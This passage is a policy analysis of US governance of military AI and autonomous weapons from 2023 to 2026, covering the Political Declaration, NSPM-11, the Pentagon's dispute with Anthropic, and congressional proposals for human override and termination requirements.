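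Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the Defense Department must have a monitoring regime to detect changes in the weapon's environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. This monitoring might lead commanders to ground a type of munition or send it back for reprogramming, but it would be too slow to stop one already in the air.

### What the promise is worth

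The Declaration creates no legal obligations. Endorsing states say that they will implement the measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about implementation and keep talking to one another. The text provides for no inspections or penalties. It can give officials inside a defense ministry grounds to ask for a safeguard, and give other governments a public promise to cite when a safeguard is missing. The Declaration adds little restraint on the Pentagon, whose own directive has the stronger "Governable" wording, so any real effect would have to be on other countries.

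Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, published by the Pentagon's news service, reported that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by mid-November 2023. The number had risen to 54 by 19 March 2024, when the State Department opened a two-day plenary meeting with 161 participants from 60 countries. At least a few of those countries had therefore not endorsed it. According to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), the endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The U.S. State Department (2023) had described the planned work as sharing best practices, holding expert exchanges and helping to build capacity.

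Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye are among the endorsers. The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* listed China, Russia, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Brazil among the countries that had not endorsed before the plenary, and quoted a critic who called the group "a hodgepodge of nations" that lacked the countries whose military AI is most worrying. Israel's absence matters here because the Harpy is an Israeli weapon. In Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, analysts said China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options.

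### A workable norm or a substitute for a treaty

Steene and Jenks present the Declaration as a first step from which states can develop stronger norms by comparing their practices. The best argument for this approach is that the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which works by consensus, had not agreed by 2023 on a definition of the weapons or on whether to write a treaty. A political declaration needs only willing signatories. It can also cover software that recommends targets to people, which the Geneva talks mostly leave aside.

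Campaigners for a treaty saw the Declaration as an obstacle. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked its commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in the UN discussions, and noted that the United States had announced it a week before a conference on autonomous weapons in Costa Rica. One of the campaign's officials called it an attempt to "radically undermine" efforts toward a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) called the Declaration a positive signal but an inadequate response.

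The campaigners are right that the text contains no new rules, and the November revision strengthened this criticism. Their claim that it displaces a treaty is harder to support. The Declaration says it is "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere, and Austria, which proposed negotiating a binding instrument in 2018, later chaired one of its working groups. A clear majority of states in the Geneva talks favored a binding instrument, but the consensus rule and opposition from the United States and other military powers had blocked one for years before the Declaration.

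Pressure for a treaty has also continued. In August 2026, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a legally binding instrument, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). A month later, ministers and UN officials urged states to open negotiations at a review conference that November, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

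### After A Coruña

It is unclear how much support the Declaration still has in Washington. The closest evidence comes from a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started and where the United States unveiled the Declaration. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, the United States declined to endorse the outcome document, "Pathways to Action", though it had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits. China, which had endorsed only the first, did not endorse it either.

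At the summit, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the joint declaration, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), and the total had reached 40 when RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) appeared three weeks later. More than 60 had endorsed the 2024 document, which was also non-binding. The new declaration's 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Delegates blamed tension between the United States and Europe for some countries' reluctance to sign, and a UN researcher who advised on the process said that some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, but neither explanation came from the American government.

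The United States did not withdraw from its own Declaration by refusing to sign a Dutch and South Korean document, and the two share many principles. But the Declaration depends on the United States more than the summits do, because the State Department convened its plenary and the United States helped chair its working groups. The summits have other hosts, and the Netherlands and South Korea have also sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI. The second resolution called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026.

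## The 2026 order to update the directive, and Congress's response

On 9 January 2026, a month before the A Coruña summit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI vendors to allow the military "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, writes that the order implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints. A public dispute followed with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

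Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded to be allowed to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to drop either limit. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*.

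The directive permits autonomous weapons that pass senior review, so Anthropic's limit was stricter than the government's policy. The Pentagon could fairly object that a supplier was overriding rules that accountable officials had set. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

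But a use can be "lawful" and still breach the directive, and the department can rewrite the directive at any time. A vendor that wants a lasting limit on autonomous weapons therefore has a reason to put one in the contract, where a change of policy would not remove it.

### What NSPM-11 orders

President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on AI, on 5 June 2026. Section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, and requires a review every year after that instead of every ten years.

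The memorandum contains few details about what should change. The update must account for the rapid evolution of AI, ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and fit the general policy in section 2. That policy includes both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing, so officials could cite it to support either cutting back senior review or keeping it.

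Section 2(c) requires the national security agencies to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability, the quality most relevant to stopping a weapon, is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed".

This definition goes further than the directive's termination clause in one respect. It says a controllable system should be open to correction whenever it goes wrong, while the clause takes effect only at a weapon's preset limits. But corrective action need not mean ending an attack, and the definition doesn't say how quickly it must happen. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon is stricter about timing, since the operator must be able to intervene before unacceptable damage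 occurs.

The memorandum's wording leaves unclear whether the loitering munition that loses its link 15 minutes into a 40-minute search is still controllable. Nobody can monitor or correct it in flight, so on a strict reading it is not controllable for the remaining 25 minutes. On a looser reading, it is controllable if the department can study the results afterward and reprogram the rest of the stock. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, takes the strict view in the commentary with Horowitz, describing a system that is "severable the moment it goes wrong".

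Further rules may do so, though they may not be public. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex within 90 days and standardized methods of testing AI within 120 days.

### Who may switch it off

Section 2(c) also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or disable or degrade it. Nguyen and Horowitz describe this as a ban on vendors' "kill switches". Under section 3(b), agencies must terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in section 2. Agencies can grant exceptions lasting up to a year.

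None of this conflicts with operator override, because a commander may still shut a weapon down even though the vendor may not. The distinction makes military sense because a company that could remotely disable a ship's defensive gun could get the crew killed, and so could a hacker who broke into the company's network.

The drawback is that the vendor may be the first to discover a fault. Suppose its engineers find that a software update makes munitions mistake weather radars for military ones. They could warn the Pentagon but could not disable the munitions on their own. The sentence on disabling systems ends by forbidding companies to "materially modify" a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Nguyen reads that condition as also applying to disabling, which would let the Pentagon approve a shutdown in an emergency. If it applies only to modification, the vendor is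 barred from having the ability to disable the system, even with approval.

Nguyen thinks the memorandum gives the government control of a deployed system but leaves open whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as a lawful use.

### The missing update

The deadline passed on 3 September, and as of early December 2026 there was no public sign of an updated directive. The 2023 version, with its clauses on termination, human judgment and senior review, is therefore still the latest public text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without publishing it, although it published both earlier versions.

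Congress might be the first to hear of a change to the directive. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of making one, according to the Congressional Research Service. The notice comes after the change, and the committees have no vote on the change itself. The act for fiscal year 2026 includes a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons, which LawAI, a legal research organization, lists among the act's notable AI measures.

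Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 version, is fairly relaxed about a new one. He and Nguyen write in their commentary that people already expected an update, that it makes sense given the pace of the technology, and that clearer language would help now that the public reads a document meant for bureaucrats. Horowitz told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. He questions whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

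Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, was more worried. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, he questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of how changes might endanger American troops (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He argued partly on strategic grounds, saying that an enemy that learns how to fool a hastily fielded weapon could make it kill civilians in an allied country, and that the country might then close its bases or airspace to American forces.

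Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether the department had assessed this threat to its bases, and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body working on such weapons, had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. He asked for answers by 26 June and had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

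The letter says the 2023 directive ensures that weapons "allow for termination". The directive does ensure that weapons end an engagement themselves when they reach its limits of time and area. But it has never required that a person always be able to call off an attack, so the letter overstates the directive if that is what it means.

### Congress tries to put the rules into law

*Americans for Responsible Innovation's NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons (2026)* urged lawmakers to use the annual defense bill to write the standard of human judgment into law. The advocacy group complained that the directive does not define the standard and that the Pentagon can rewrite the policy "anytime, with no vote in Congress".

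The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 in June. The draft would write the existing senior review process into law and require "appropriate levels of human judgment". *Bloomberg Law's Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying (2026)* reports that the draft would in effect ban the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without such judgment. The draft does not explain what levels are appropriate, so the ban would keep the directive's central ambiguity.

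The draft is more specific about stopping a weapon. As Liang describes it, systems must let operators supervise them, include methods for intervention or termination, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They must also give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. Even when nobody could intervene in time, investigators could use these records to find out why a weapon attacked the wrong target. A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

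Most of this language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The bill would have operators keep "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended or illegal behavior (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). The wording closely resembles the Pentagon's "Governable" principle, but it specifies that a person stops the system, which the principle leaves open.

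Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, supplied another large part of the draft, including its standard of "ultimate human responsibility". The *Office of Senator Kelly's Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (2026)* covers the ability "to supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force", but only "when appropriate given system design". A program office could therefore argue that an override is not appropriate for a missile designed to work without a data link. If the qualification were removed, an operator override could become compulsory for weapons that the directive now allows to go without one. The phrase "intervention or termination" is also open to interpretation, since a timer that ends the attack is arguably a method of termination.

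O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that Kelly's measure would codify the 2023 directive and effectively override the president's order by preventing the Pentagon from removing humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The measure would limit what an update could drop, but it would not put a human into every engagement, because the 2023 directive doesn't require that. The committee approved the bill as a whole 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the president's defiance of Congress in going to war with Iran.

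Some of the provisions also came from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. The committee's draft prohibits using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that she had proposed in a separate bill. It also makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The Pentagon had just asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

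The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would direct the department to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but it specifies less about the result. "Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning," in *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, reports that the House text also calls for guidelines on AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force. Those guidelines would cover software that the directive does not treat as a weapon.

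The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet voted. There was no sign of a final bill by early December, so none of these provisions had become law.

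### The case for loosening the rules, and the case for caution

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date six months after officials write it, and that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries bring to the battlefield. NSPM-11 likewise criticizes earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" while competitors developed autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight.

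If American weapons had to stop whenever they lost contact with an operator, an enemy could defeat them with a jammer. Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, describes the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets where radio control is impossible.

The 2023 directive that Trump ordered the Pentagon to update has no such rule, however, so the jamming argument is weaker against it than against a strict version of the Senate's override requirement. The complaint about bureaucracy is hard to assess because officials have not disclosed how long senior reviews take or whether one has ever delayed a weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in urgent cases anyway. Rounds's argument is a good reason to review the directive every year, but it gives the drafters no basis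 for choosing which safeguards to remove.

Supporters of caution can point to the war in Iran, where the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data still labeled as a military site. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blamed people for not updating a database and others for building a system "fast enough to make that failure lethal". The failure was in the targeting data, not in a weapon that chose its own target, so the directive's termination clause would probably not have helped. An operator who trusts a wrong label has no more reason to abort the attack than the Patriot crews had in 2003. The strike shows why faster targeting needs better checks beforehand.

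### Weapons that are semi-autonomous only by policy

An update could matter a lot even if the Pentagon bought no new weapons. Tan points out in Just Security that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Anduril's Altius drone is apparently one of them.

A person's power to stop an attack by a weapon of this kind depends partly on procedure. A change in the rules, perhaps with a change of settings, could let an attack that would have needed a person's approval go ahead unless someone objects. Combatant commanders now need specific approval to use the weapon that way unless an exemption applies, but a one-sentence change to the directive could relax that restriction.

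Tan wants the Pentagon to clarify the directive's definitions rather than overhaul it, for example by specifying how narrow a "specific target group" must be. Tan also notes that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms rather than in a single weapon. The termination clause would be hard to apply to such a network. If one machine finds a target, another assigns it and a third fires, designers would need to know which machine must track the time limit and which must stop.

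The Pentagon's targeting doctrine may also be moving toward more autonomy. *Life.ru's Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах (2026)*, from a Russian news outlet, relayed a Bloomberg report in June that a revision of the doctrine foresees a larger role for AI. *Sputnik's 媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用 (2026)*, from a Russian state outlet, added that humans initiate actions under the current rules, but the revised doctrine raises the possibility that AI could initiate them under human control. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision followed years of study.

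These accounts are secondhand, so the exact wording is uncertain. If they are right, the change would make operator override much more important. A person who initiates an attack exercises judgment beforehand, but if AI initiates it, the person's main contribution may be to notice a mistake and stop the attack, which Hawley found people do badly.

Hegseth announced a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters, and a Pentagon memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin initial operations, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation doesn't come. The Senate committee's draft provides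 for a similar command responsible for joint training and doctrine. With that responsibility, its staff could shape how commanders set limits of time and area before a launch and how operators learn to recognize an attack they should stop.
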